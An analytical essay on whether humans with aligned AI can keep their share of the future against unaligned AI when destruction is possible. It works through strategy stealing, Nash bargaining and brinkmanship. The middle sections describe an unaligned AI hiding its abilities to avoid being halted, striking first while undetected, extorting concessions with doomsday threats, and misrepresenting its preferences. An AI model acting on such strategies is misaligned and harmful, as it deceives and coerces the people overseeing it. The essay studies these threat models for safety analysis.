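# Destructive threats and the balance of attack and defence between aligned and unaligned AI

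## The argument that a majority can match any strategy, and how destruction breaks it

Aligned AI tries to do what the humans it serves want, while unaligned AI pursues goals those humans do not share. A world may well contain both at once, since some developers will get alignment right and others will not. The two kinds would then compete for money, computers, land and eventually resources beyond Earth.

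One hopeful view of that competition is that if humans start with most of the resources and have aligned AI to help them, they should end up with most of the future, because they can copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain ground. Destruction is a particular problem for this view, because a group that wants to live in the world cannot always benefit from wrecking it or threatening to.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the usual statement of the hopeful view in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He hopes that if unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and humans hold the other 99%, humans will keep about 99% of the long-run future, in expectation. This depends on his assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence has to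 be what he calls flexible, meaning that humans can decide later what to do with it, because people do not yet know what they want from the far future.

In game theory, a "strategy stealing" proof shows that the second player in a symmetric game cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could use it instead. Christiano's argument depends on competitive symmetry, meaning that equal resources bring equal influence whatever the holder's values.

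The condition looks reasonable for ordinary ways of getting rich. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. A majority can also favour partners who share its values, and it has more of them to choose from. Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption, and treats it as a plausible default to reason from while looking for places where it fails. He also thinks that present decisions mostly change who gets what. They hardly change the total to be divided, because that depends on distant stars, and a delay of some decades in reaching them would reduce it little. He allows one exception, in a parenthesis, which is that present decisions could also cause extinction.

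### Taylor's theorem

The 99% figure rests on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. The theorem concerns a game in which n players each pick an action and receive a share of a prize. The shares can also depend on a fact x about the environment that the players may not know. The game is unit-sum, meaning that no share is negative and the shares always add up to one, so the players can redistribute the prize but cannot shrink it. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same.

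Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows the other side's policy. This holds whatever x turns out to be. A policy is a probability distribution over the actions of a coalition's members.

The proof for k = 100 splits the humans into 99 groups, each the size of the unaligned minority. Each group draws its actions, independently of the others, from the distribution that the minority uses. All 100 groups are then the same size and behave alike, so by symmetry each has the same expected share. The shares add up to one, so each group's expected share is 1/100, and the 99 human groups together have an expected share of 99/100. The humans do not need to know x, and the groups do not need to coordinate with one another.

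The theorem guarantees a majority only its proportional share, and not even that when the majority can't be divided evenly into groups the size of the minority. Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the rarer colour divide the money. A team of two that plays one red and one blue always beats the other three, who together lose three dollars if they all choose the same colour and fifty cents if they split. If payoffs are converted to shares of a prize by adding one to each and dividing by five, the three get at most half the prize despite being 60% of the players. This problem disappears at 99 against 1, because 99 divides evenly into groups of one, and at 97 against 3 it reduces the majority's share by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

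Knowing the other side's policy is a more serious requirement. Taylor also points out that a real actor's best move depends on its position and what it owns, so an "action" in her game has to mean something like a method for turning one's circumstances into a plan for gaining resources. She leaves open how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour well enough to copy it.

### Which premises fail

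Destruction can remove either of two premises in the proof: that the shares always add up to one, and that the players are interchangeable.

If any group could build a weapon that ruins everything for everybody, the game would still be symmetric, so all 100 groups would still have equal expected shares. But the last step of the proof would fail. Copying preserves the ratio between the two sides but not the total amount, so each group would expect a hundredth of whatever survives.

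If an unaligned AI releases a plague that kills people but leaves machines running, and so inherits the universe, the shares still add up to one, but the AI holds all of them. The players are no longer interchangeable, because a human group that released the same plague would get nothing. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay that restates Christiano's argument with competing hedge funds, describes the same difficulty, which is that an AI's power might grow if all the humans were dead, while humanity's would not. The essay tentatively suggests that humans copy the AI's ways of thinking up plans rather than the plans themselves. That would help with defence, because an aligned AI that can think up the plague can also start work on a vaccine, but humans would still have no use for the plague itself.

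### Christiano's three destructive cases

Christiano listed eleven ways his assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be a failure of alignment, in which people can build smart AI but cannot get it to serve them, and so cannot use it to copy others' strategies. Several more concern persuasion, institutions and the drift of values between generations, and three concern destruction.

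Christiano calls one of them human fragility. Aligned AI has to keep humans alive, partly because they want to live and partly because it needs them around to find out what they want. An AI that cares only about making paperclips doesn't have to, so it could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano notes that the asymmetry may also run the other way, since values held in machines depend on complicated infrastructure. He thinks that, as a last resort, humans could workably go into some kind of storage and be revived later. He expects most people would hate a world that required this, but thinks it almost certainly will not come to that. He does not estimate how much humans might concede before resorting to storage.

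Value-sensitive bargaining is the case closest to blackmail. Suppose 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless everyone agrees to an even split. If the threat works, the Y-agents' share rises from 1% to 50%. The X-agents cannot match this threat, because they would be risking their own 99% to gain at most 1%. How much such a threat should yield is a question for bargaining theory. Christiano has no strong view of how severe the problem is but says he could imagine it being a big deal.

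The Y-agents' demand is extortion, which means demanding a concession by threatening harm that one would otherwise have no reason to cause. They want half of an intact world, and they threaten to ruin it only to make the X-agents concede. The threat is also compellence, because it is meant to force an action, whereas deterrence is meant to prevent one. Mutual assured destruction is the familiar case of deterrence. It rests on the premise, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call counterintuitive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), that each side's threat of nuclear force might discourage the other from escalating. They expect something similar between states that could sabotage each other's AI projects.

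In the remaining case, some agents are reckless. They care less than others whether the world survives, or do not care at all, so they can use productive but risky strategies that cautious agents refuse. Copying, the method used in the proof, works badly here. Suppose a technology speeds up growth, but each group that adopts it runs a separate 2% risk of destroying everything. The total risk is 2% if only the unaligned AI adopts it, but if the 99 human groups copy the AI to keep pace, the chance that the world survives is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

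Christiano does not think recklessness is a big deal, because causing extinction by accident is much harder than causing it by trying to kill everyone. Wei Dai, a frequent critic in the comments on the post, replied that some humans do want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI with that aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and thought it might deserve its own place on the list. He also counts as reckless both dangerous technologies and commitments that help in bargaining but risk losing part of the universe, and his comparison of accidents with deliberate killing does not address the commitments.

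### Striking first

A different objection is that copying comes too late. One commenter on Christiano's post described a duel in which the slower gunfighter plans to copy the faster one's strategy. That strategy is to shoot first, so the slower gunfighter has already been shot by the time he sees it. Similarly, if one side can eliminate the other in a single attack, any survivors will lack the means to copy it.

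The standard reply is that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist, not that anyone copy it from the opponent. The slower gunfighter, for example, can think of shooting first without seeing it done. Christiano made the same clarification in the discussion. He imagines the aligned AI running whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy, and so arriving at a comparable plan by itself.

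This reading of the assumption is correct, and Taylor's theorem holds even if the groups fight to the death. Suppose each of the 100 groups has an equal chance of eliminating all the others and taking everything. Ninety-nine of the 100 possible winners are human, so the expected human share is still 99%. Few people would want to live through that contest, but the theorem still applies because it covers expected shares, which still add up to one.

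The objection becomes strong again if the unaligned AI is hidden. To match a surprise attack on humanity, humans would have to launch an overwhelming attack on the rogue AI, which they cannot do if they don't know it exists. This breaks the symmetry that the proof needs. The same commenter thought that a group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win today by such means. He gave no calculation, and the figure depends on the resources that attack and defence actually require.

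An AI in this position would have reason to hide its abilities. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), humans cannot tell a capable aligned AI from a capable misaligned one, and a misaligned one would be harmful enough that they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A misaligned AI therefore gets nothing if it displays its abilities and does better if it conceals them, even after accounting for the effort of concealment. The same is true of an aligned AI, so concealment alone would not prove hostility. This result holds only while highly capable AIs are rare enough; above a threshold, the model has no equilibrium in which everyone plays a fixed strategy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether humans would in practice notice a misaligned AI in time.

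How tempting a first strike is depends on what the victim can still do afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works this out for nuclear powers, as a contrast to a race between rival developers of artificial general intelligence. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I the fixed cost of acting. The strike pays once the prize is worth more than

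V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1 and D = 10, a strike that works nine times in ten is worthwhile for any prize above about 2.2, while one that works once in ten needs a prize above 100. Forces that survive the first blow therefore provide much of the deterrence. The race has no equivalent in the paper, because the paper assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain. That is a strong assumption about the technology, and a hidden AI with 1% of the world's resources would not automatically meet it.

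### Stopping the minority instead of copying it

Copying guarantees a majority a minimum result, but in some games a majority can do far better. Taylor also proved this, using a game in which everyone who names the most popular option shares the prize. A majority that picks one option at random and sticks to it always wins, while outsiders have to guess which option it picked. With enough options, the majority takes nearly the whole prize. Similarly, humans with 99% of the resources could coordinate to find the unaligned systems and shut them down, without needing a plague of their own.

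This option is dangerous because a majority's power to stop a minority can give the minority a reason to move early. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that can stay peaceful or seize control, and human authorities that can trust it or strike first. Once the AI has no positive reason to prefer peace, striking first is the humans' best choice whatever the AI does. An AI that expects the strike has more reason to fight, though the paper mentions this effect without including it in the model.

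Whether defenders can stop an attack depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with the resources a defender needs to stop it. In the 99-to-1 case, if the humans could put everything they own into defence, they could match the AI until defence took 99 times the resources of attack. But if the AI can choose any one of ten domains and attack it with all its resources, while the humans must defend all ten in advance, the break-even ratio falls to about ten. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* stresses that winning in one domain could be enough to break the whole defence, and adds that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI does not. It concludes that the balance remains uncertain, so a world with many AI systems might face an existential threat even after someone has solved alignment.

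### Blocking, conceding and copying

Arguments about destructive strategies often treat three questions as one: whether the defender can block the attack, whether threatening it can extract concessions, and whether the other side can copy it. The answers can differ within a single case. Nobody may be able to block a doomsday device that kills everyone, including its owner, but an owner who wants to live may gain nothing by threatening to use it. Humans could build the same plague as an unaligned AI, but it would not harm the AI. If they had a vaccine ready, they would lose only what they spent on it, even though they could not copy the threat.

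## Bargaining theory: what a threat of destruction does to the division

Christiano did not work out how much his group with 1% of the world could gain by threatening to destroy it. The usual starting point is a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who would both gain by cooperating but could do so in several ways, some better for one and some for the other. His solution depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Each side's gain from an agreement is how much better off it would be than at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement that gives the largest product of the two gains.

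Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash assigned each object one number for how much Bill wants it and another for how much Jack does. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a larger product. If they fail to agree, each keeps his own objects.

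Nash derived the product from four requirements. The agreement should leave no alternative that both sides would prefer, and sides in identical positions should gain equally. Removing options that the two would not have chosen should not change their choice. Nor should the choice depend on the units used to measure each person's wants, so doubling all of Bill's numbers should make no difference.

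To prove this, we rescale the numbers so that each side gains exactly one at the agreement with the largest product. No available agreement can then have gains totalling more than two, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a product above one, which is the maximum. We can therefore add imaginary options until the two sides' positions are identical, without letting any total exceed two. In this larger set, the only agreement that is equal and wastes nothing is the one where each side gains one, so that agreement is chosen. Removing the imaginary options does not change the choice.

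Nash left threats out of this paper. He assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so Bill could not threaten to break Jack's knife. But the rule works with any disagreement point, including a ruined world.

### The 99-to-1 case

Suppose the whole future is worth 1 and each side's utility equals its share. The valuations below are hypothetical and only illustrate how Nash's rule behaves in Christiano's example.

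If each side keeps what it has when talks fail, the disagreement point is (0.99, 0.01), with the majority's payoff first. These payoffs already add up to one, so there is nothing to bargain over and the split stays 99 to 1. If the minority can instead commit to destroying everything unless it gets a deal, the disagreement point becomes (0, 0). The product of the two shares is then largest when they are equal, so the minority's share rises from 1% to 50%.

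In general, when utility is linear, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever agreement adds. If M and m are the disagreement payoffs of the majority and the minority, the minority's share is

(1 + m − M) / 2.

| What happens if talks fail | Disagreement point (majority, minority) | Majority's share | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its holdings | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
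| The minority destroys everything | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the minority values the destroyed world at 0.4 | (0, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The same, but the majority rates destruction at −0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The same, but the majority's utility is the square root of its share | (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The even split does not depend on the minority having 1% of the resources. A group with a millionth of the world's resources would also get half if it could destroy the rest. So once one side has a doomsday threat, Nash's rule no longer gives the proportional division that Christiano hoped for.

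In the third row, the minority places some value on the ruins, as people who wanted a barren universe would. If it valued them at 1 or more, no offer could satisfy it. In the fourth row, the majority thinks extinction is worse than surviving and owning nothing, as many people would say about their children's future. If the majority rates extinction at −1, the formula leaves it nothing.

Humans cannot undo this by building a doomsday device of their own. If talks fail, the world is destroyed whether one side carries out its threat or both do, so the disagreement point is still (0, 0) and the split is still even. Copying protected the majority in Taylor's proof, but it does not help humans here, because the first threat has already reduced their fallback to zero. They would need a threat that hurts the AI more than it hurts them, perhaps one aimed at something only the AI values.

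### Choosing threats in advance

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his bargaining theory to situations where threats can play a role. In his game, both players first bind themselves to threats, and then each demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, both threats take effect.

The players choose their threats to influence the eventual bargain. In the linear case, by the formula above, the minority tries to maximise m − M and the majority tries to minimise it. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, even though both sides gain from reaching an agreement.

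Carrying out a good threat would therefore hurt the other side more than the side making it. Suppose the minority could burn 0.3 of the majority's 0.99, losing its own 0.01 in the process. The disagreement point would be (0.69, 0), and the minority would get 0.155 instead of 0.01. If both sides would lose the same amount, the threat would gain the minority nothing. Destroying everything is such a strong threat in the 99-to-1 case because the majority would lose 0.99 and the minority only 0.01. The minority gains half the difference, which is 0.49.

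By the same arithmetic, defence reduces what the minority can extract. Suppose the majority could stop nine attempts in ten, and would confiscate the attacker's 1% each time it did. If talks fail, the majority's expected payoff is then 0.9 and the minority's is zero, so the minority can get only 5% by bargaining. If the majority could stop 98 attempts in 100, the minority would get 1%, which it already has. Imperfect defences can therefore still remove most of the profit from extortion, although at 98% an attempt would still have a 2% chance of destroying the world.

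Adam Kalai, a computer scientist, and Ehud Kalai, a game theorist, reached the same division by a different method. Their "coco" value, short for cooperative-competitive, applies to two-player games in which the players can pay each other. It splits every outcome into two parts that add up to the original payoffs. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs. In the competitive part, the player who did better receives half the difference between the payoffs, and the other loses the same amount.

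Both players want the cooperative part to be as large as possible, so they can agree on the outcome with the highest total. The competitive part is a zero-sum game, which has a definite value if both sides play as well as they can. A player's coco value is half the highest total plus whatever it can secure in the competitive part.

In the 99-to-1 case the highest total is 1, so each side starts with 0.5. If nobody destroys anything, the majority is 0.98 ahead in the competition and wins half of that, 0.49. But the minority can always bring the difference to zero by destroying everything, so the competition is worth nothing to either side, and each ends up with 0.5.

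The minority receives 0.49 for a weapon that it never uses. If both sides expected the coco value to settle their disputes, both would have a reason to develop more harmful weapons. Some theorists therefore look for solutions that give extortionists nothing. The result could also be read as an unpleasant but correct account of what a group with such a weapon could get from people who had no prior agreement with it.

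### Risk aversion

The last row of the table changes only the majority's attitude to risk. It assumes that the majority's utility is the square root of its share, so a guaranteed quarter of the world is as good to the majority as an even chance of getting all of it or nothing. The product to maximise is √x × (1 − x), where x is the majority's share, and it peaks when x is one third.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved that when two players bargain over outcomes that involve no chance, Nash's solution gives a player more utility the more risk-averse the opponent is. A risk-averse player gives up more to be sure of an agreement, and under Nash's assumptions the opponent knows this. Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) also finds that a player does better against a more risk-averse opponent, in a different model where each side chooses how tough to be and toughness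 can make the talks collapse.

Humans may well be much more risk-averse than square-root utility implies. Most people could live very well on a tiny part of the universe, so losing the last few percent would matter far more to them than losing the first half. If the majority's utility were its share raised to the power 0.1, Nash's rule would leave it only 9% of the resources, but it would value them at 79% of the whole. With square-root utility, it would get a third of the resources and value them at 58% of the whole. The majority therefore loses less by its own standards than its loss of resources suggests, and the difference is largest when the majority is easiest to extort.

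By the same theorem, humans would do better if the AI were the risk-averse side. If the AI's utility were the square root of its share and humans' utility were linear in theirs, humans would get two thirds. Nash's theory takes these attitudes to risk as given, so it can't be used to predict which kind of AI to expect.

### How many bargainers, and how strong

An even split between two sides treats 99% of the world's owners as a single bargainer. Nash's rule extends to any number of players, and the division depends heavily on that number. Suppose 99 human groups and one AI must all consent to a deal, and everyone gets nothing without one. The product of the 100 shares is largest when each share is 1%, so humans keep 99%. The result is the same if the human groups aren't selfish and each cares about the total human share X, because the product is then X^99 × (1 − X), which also peaks at X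 = 0.99.

In theory, then, humans would do much better with 99 negotiators than with one, which is a strange result. An AI would also have a reason to divide itself, because the split would be even again if 99 copies of it each had to consent.

The coco value also extends to many players but gives a different answer. The extension calculates how far ahead each camp would finish in a fight, for every way of dividing the players into two opposing camps. A player receives the average lead of the camps it could belong to, with every size of camp counting equally. If only the AI has a doomsday device, any camp that includes the AI and holds less than half the world can avoid finishing behind by destroying everything, while larger camps with the AI keep their lead. The AI's average is 25.5%.

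If all 100 groups have doomsday devices, whichever camp is behind can reduce the difference to zero. Only the full set of 100 has a lead, because it has no opponents, so each group receives 1%. Copying a doomsday threat therefore helps separate human groups in this model, though it does nothing for a united majority. But each group would have to care only about its own share and be ready to kill the other 98 human groups to get it. Human groups that share the same values could hardly make that threat convincing.

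*Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* uses a related scheme, in which every set of players chooses a joint threat before a settlement rule divides the total. In Ray and Vohra's *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (2024), for a broad class of games, each coalition's threat is the Nash bargain its members would reach by themselves. This approach suits groups that can leave and prosper alone, which the 99 human groups could not do if the AI then destroyed the world.

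Another objection to Nash's rule is that a side's power in a conflict does not affect its share of the gains from avoiding one. Nash's symmetry requirement expresses equal bargaining skill, but Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, think power should also affect the share. They imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of ten euros. If they go to court, lawyers take seven, the stronger sibling gets two and the weaker gets one. Nash's rule splits the seven euros saved by avoiding court equally, giving the stronger sibling 5.50 and the weaker 4.50.

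Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings would first agree to take what they could get in court anyway, two euros for the stronger and one for the weaker. That would leave seven euros in dispute, and fighting over those would again favour the stronger sibling. Repeating the argument gives the stronger sibling two thirds of the ten euros, or about 6.67.

The two approaches give very different results when destruction is almost total. Suppose a conflict would ruin 99% of the world and leave the rest divided 99 to 1 in the majority's favour. Nash's rule gives the majority about 50.5%. The method of Esteban and Sákovics gives it 99%, provided that a conflict over any smaller part would leave what survives divided in the same proportions. If instead an AI's machines survived and most human property did not, their method would give the AI a similarly large share.

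Their method requires that disagreement leave something intact, so it has no starting point in Christiano's original example. It is also hard to apply in practice. The siblings can set aside three euros and take only the other seven to court, but nobody can use a doomsday device on just the part of the world still in dispute. An extortionist would have no reason to accept the first partial agreement, because that would remove most of what makes its threat effective. Nash's even split therefore looks more defensible for a threat of total destruction than for the inheritance, at least if each side is a single bargainer.

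### Threats that someone has to carry out

All these calculations assume that the minority would carry out its threat and that the majority believes it would. But once talks have failed, a minority that wants to live in the world does better to keep its 1% than to destroy everything. It therefore needs a commitment, a step taken in advance that binds it to carry out the threat even if it would later prefer not to. Nash's 1953 game assumes this commitment. The majority might instead commit itself first to refusing every demand.

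A minority that values the ruins at 0.4 does not have this problem. It would rather have 0.4 than its 1%, so it would carry out the threat without a binding device. This makes it much more dangerous than its larger share in the table suggests. Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. If the majority cannot check them, an extortionist AI that gets nothing from the ruins has a reason to claim that it values them at 0.4, because it can then ask for 70% instead of 50%.

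Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, accept that enforcing threats is a problem in Nash's one-off game. They extend his reasoning to a game that continues indefinitely, where the problem is much less serious. Their extension helps with a threat such as a strike, which a union can carry out for a week and then continue or call off. It helps much less with a threat of total destruction, because carrying it out leaves no later period in which the minority could benefit from having done so.

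A threat that everyone believes may still not produce an equal split. Rasmusen points out that when two sides demand shares of a pie, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole, many divisions are stable. Splits of 80 to 20 and 99 to 1 are both stable because neither side gains by changing its demand alone. If the minority is sure that the majority will demand 99%, its best choice is to accept 1%. Nash singled out the equal split by making it uncertain exactly where demands become incompatible, then shrinking that uncertainty toward zero. His deduction includes no evidence from actual negotiations that real bargainers would settle there.

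Rasmusen's own model gives a reason why the two sides might split the pie equally. A side that bargains harder gets a larger share but makes the talks more likely to collapse. The side with the larger share would lose more from a collapse, so it has less reason to be tough, and the shares end up equal. In his simplest example, however, the talks collapse half the time, so each side expects only a quarter of the pie. He shows that the risk of collapse can be made as small as one likes by assuming that it rises more abruptly as toughness increases. We can't tell from the model which assumption fits a negotiation over a doomsday device.

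Allowing time for offers and counteroffers does not generally lead to a single predicted outcome either. *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (Houba and Wen, 2007) studies negotiations in which the players can hurt each other between offers, as a union and an employer can. Such games generally have many equilibria, including some with long delays and some with no agreement, even though neither side has private information.

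When the sides hide something from each other, they can end up fighting even if both behave sensibly. In Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996), either bargainer can stop negotiating and try to impose a settlement by force. One side then wins everything, but the fight harms both, and neither knows exactly how much it would harm the other.

A simplified example shows how bargaining can end in war. Suppose an AI that owns 1% of the world has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. The war would cost the AI the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.3 of the world, so it expects to end up with either 0.4 or 0.2 by fighting. Humans think there is a 25% chance that the AI's cost is 0.1, and their own cost would be 0.1. If they offer 0.4, the AI accepts and they keep 0.6. If they offer 0.2, they have a 75% chance of keeping 0.8 and a 25% chance of a war that leaves them with 0.4 on average.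 The lower offer is worth 0.7 to them on average, so they make it and accept the risk of war. If war follows, both sides do worse than they would have with an offer slightly above 0.4.

In Powell's model, war is least likely when the division the sides expect from fighting is close to the one they already have. An AI with 1% of the world's resources and an even chance of winning the rest would expect far more from fighting than it already has.

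## Brinkmanship theory: why the side with less to lose can accept more risk

A threat to destroy everything is hard to believe unless the threatener has bound itself to carry it out, because a threatener who wants to live would rather back down. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described a weaker threat that requires less commitment, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. One side starts something dangerous that it cannot fully control, and the danger continues until the other side gives way. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) describes this tactic, known as brinkmanship, as a deliberate and controlled loss of control.

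Schelling imagined two climbers, tied together, at the edge of a cliff. If the ground is firm, neither can frighten the other by walking up to the edge, because neither would jump. But a climber who steps closer on loose ground might slip and pull the other down, so the other has reason to be afraid.

Dixit and colleagues apply the idea to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy could not credibly threaten nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but he could impose a naval blockade that created some risk of war for as long as the missiles stayed. The risk had to be high enough to make Khrushchev comply and low enough for Kennedy to bear. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1% and 1%. Ellsberg later decided the higher estimates were right, because he had not known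 how much control the leaders were losing.

### Critical risk

Ellsberg had already worked out how much risk it takes to make someone give way. One of his examples was a woman who passed a New York bank teller a note saying that her glass held acid, and left with $3,420. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* gives illustrative numbers for this kind of choice. Suppose refusing does no damage if the woman is bluffing and 100 units if she throws the acid, while paying does 20 units. The teller should then pay if he thinks the chance that she will throw it is above one in five.

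In general, let R be what a side gets by holding out if nothing goes wrong, C what it gets by giving way, and D what it gets in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is p, holding out is worth (1 − p)R + pD on average. Giving way is better once p exceeds

p* = (R − C) / (R − D).

Ellsberg called this the critical risk. In Christiano's example, the majority holds 99, and the minority holds 1 and demands an even split. The minority holds out by pressing this demand, and gets 50 if the majority gives in.

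| Side | Holding out succeeds | Giving way | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 0 | 49/99, about 49% |
| Majority that rates disaster at −99 | 99 | 50 | −99 | 49/198, about 25% |
| Minority | 50 | 1 | 0 | 49/50, or 98% |
| Minority that values the ruins at 40 | 50 | 1 | 40 | None: it prefers disaster to giving way |

In the first and third rows, both sides want to avoid disaster, and each would gain 49 points by winning rather than conceding. The minority can bear twice the risk because in a disaster it would lose only the 1 point it could have kept by conceding, while the majority would lose 50.

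When disaster leaves both sides with nothing, the side with the higher critical risk is always the one whose proposal has the larger product of payoffs, so comparing critical risks gives the same ranking as Nash's rule. The product is 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the minority's proposal and 99 × 1 = 99 for the majority's.

A high critical risk doesn't guarantee success, though. The minority still has to create a 49% chance of ending the world and convince the majority that the risk is real. If defences stop nine attempts in ten, even an attempt that is sure to happen carries only a 10% risk, and the majority should refuse to hand over half. It would still give up about 10 points to avoid that risk, so a modest demand might succeed.

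The extortionist can also misjudge the victim. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used his theory to explain why American bombing did not coerce North Vietnam. On his account, the United States had to make North Vietnam perceive a risk above its critical risk. But North Vietnam cared so much about what it would have to give up that its critical risk was very high. It also had less reason than the Soviet Union in 1962 to believe that the United States would carry out its ultimate threats. Many American officials had assumed that the stakes were smaller for North Vietnam than for the United States, but Ellsberg thought they were wrong.

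A victim that fears attack may also strike first. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) also uses the term "critical risk" for the chance of enemy attack at which striking becomes better than waiting. Suppose the majority would keep 80 if it struck first, 30 if it struck just as the AI attacked, and nothing if it waited and was hit. Striking is then better than waiting once the chance of attack passes 39%, and conceding half is better than striking only above 60%. Between those two figures, the majority's best option is to strike, so brinkmanship would get the minority a war and no concession. The threat works much better for an AI that humans cannot find or hit.

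### The rationality of irrationality

An extortionist gains from seeming not to mind disaster, whether or not that is true. Schelling observed that many of the traits that make someone rational are disadvantages in certain conflicts. Ellsberg's lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given in 1959, lists ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. The threatener can commit itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, or leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do. It can also be irrational, or seem to be.

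The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn illustrated the "rationality of irrationality" with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver is watching. If the other driver isn't watching, or has thrown out his own wheel, they crash.

*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) describes Ellsberg's distinction between two kinds of madness that can be useful to a blackmailer. He may be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks there is at least a 1% chance he will take any given action. Or he may be entirely predictable but have unusual payoffs, such as not caring about the costs of war.

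In the 99-to-1 case, a 1% chance of disaster would persuade the majority to give up only about one of its 99 points. But if the minority has unusual payoffs, its threatened attack can be close to certain, which can support a demand for half. An unaligned AI that places no value on human survival might have such payoffs and still be rational.

McManus argues that extreme preferences help most when they concern only certain issues. One likely reason is that a victim gives in to end the danger, and nobody can satisfy an opponent who is extreme about everything. An AI that wanted one thing might therefore be a more successful extortionist than one that wanted the whole universe, although it would get less if it succeeded. There is little historical support for any of this. According to Gleditsch, a book by Reiter finds essentially no case in which brinkmanship led to successful coercion.

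### When neither side knows the other's resolve

A side can calculate its critical risk from its own payoffs, but the danger it faces also depends on the other side's. Dixit and colleagues model the missile crisis as a game of chicken that lasts up to 13 days. Each side knows how much it would lose in a catastrophe but not how much its opponent would, which could be anything from 0 to 10. Winning has a payoff of 1 and losing a payoff of -1, so about one opponent in ten would never concede, because it would lose less in a catastrophe than by conceding. Each day that neither side concedes brings a higher chance of catastrophe than the day before. The sides that would lose most in a catastrophe concede early, so in a long crisis both sides are ones that would lose less.

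In a one-day version where catastrophe is certain if both sides defy each other, each side should concede if its own cost of catastrophe is above √10, or about 3.2. Each side then has a 32% chance of defying, so both defy in 10% of crises and catastrophe follows, even though 90% of sides would rather lose than suffer it.

Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* models a crisis in which two states take turns bargaining and neither is certain of the other's resolve. Powell found that the more resolute state may not win, and that a state can even become less likely to win as its resolve increases. This could happen, for example, if only very determined opponents start a crisis with a state they think is resolute. He also found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. If this carries over to AI, learning what an unaligned AI wants would not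 always make a confrontation safer.

In most theories of brinkmanship, military strength hardly matters, so a majority with 99% of the resources would gain little advantage from them. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds a trade-off, in which a state that brings more force to a dispute is stronger in the fighting but also makes a nuclear disaster more likely. Its main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the resolute side. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* extends this work to accidental escalation, and finds that the risk may require states to spend either more or less on conventional forces to deter an attack. Humans might likewise be unable to use all of their superior strength against an AI that could destroy the world if the fighting spread.

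### Threats in small steps

Small risks can also make a threat credible when carrying it out in full would be suicidal. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004), Schwarz and Sonin model a blackmailer who can start a war that would hurt both sides, and a victim who can pay a continuous stream of money to prevent it. If the blackmailer can only threaten all-out war, the victim pays nothing, because the blackmailer would never start it. But if the blackmailer can take a visible action that has a small probability of leading to war, the victim may pay nearly as much as it would lose in a war.

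The blackmailer punishes a missed payment in order to protect later ones. If it let a refusal pass, the victim would conclude that it could safely stop paying altogether. Let b be the rate of payment and k the blackmailer's rate of loss after a war. Running the risk is worthwhile if

(1 − p)b ≥ pk.

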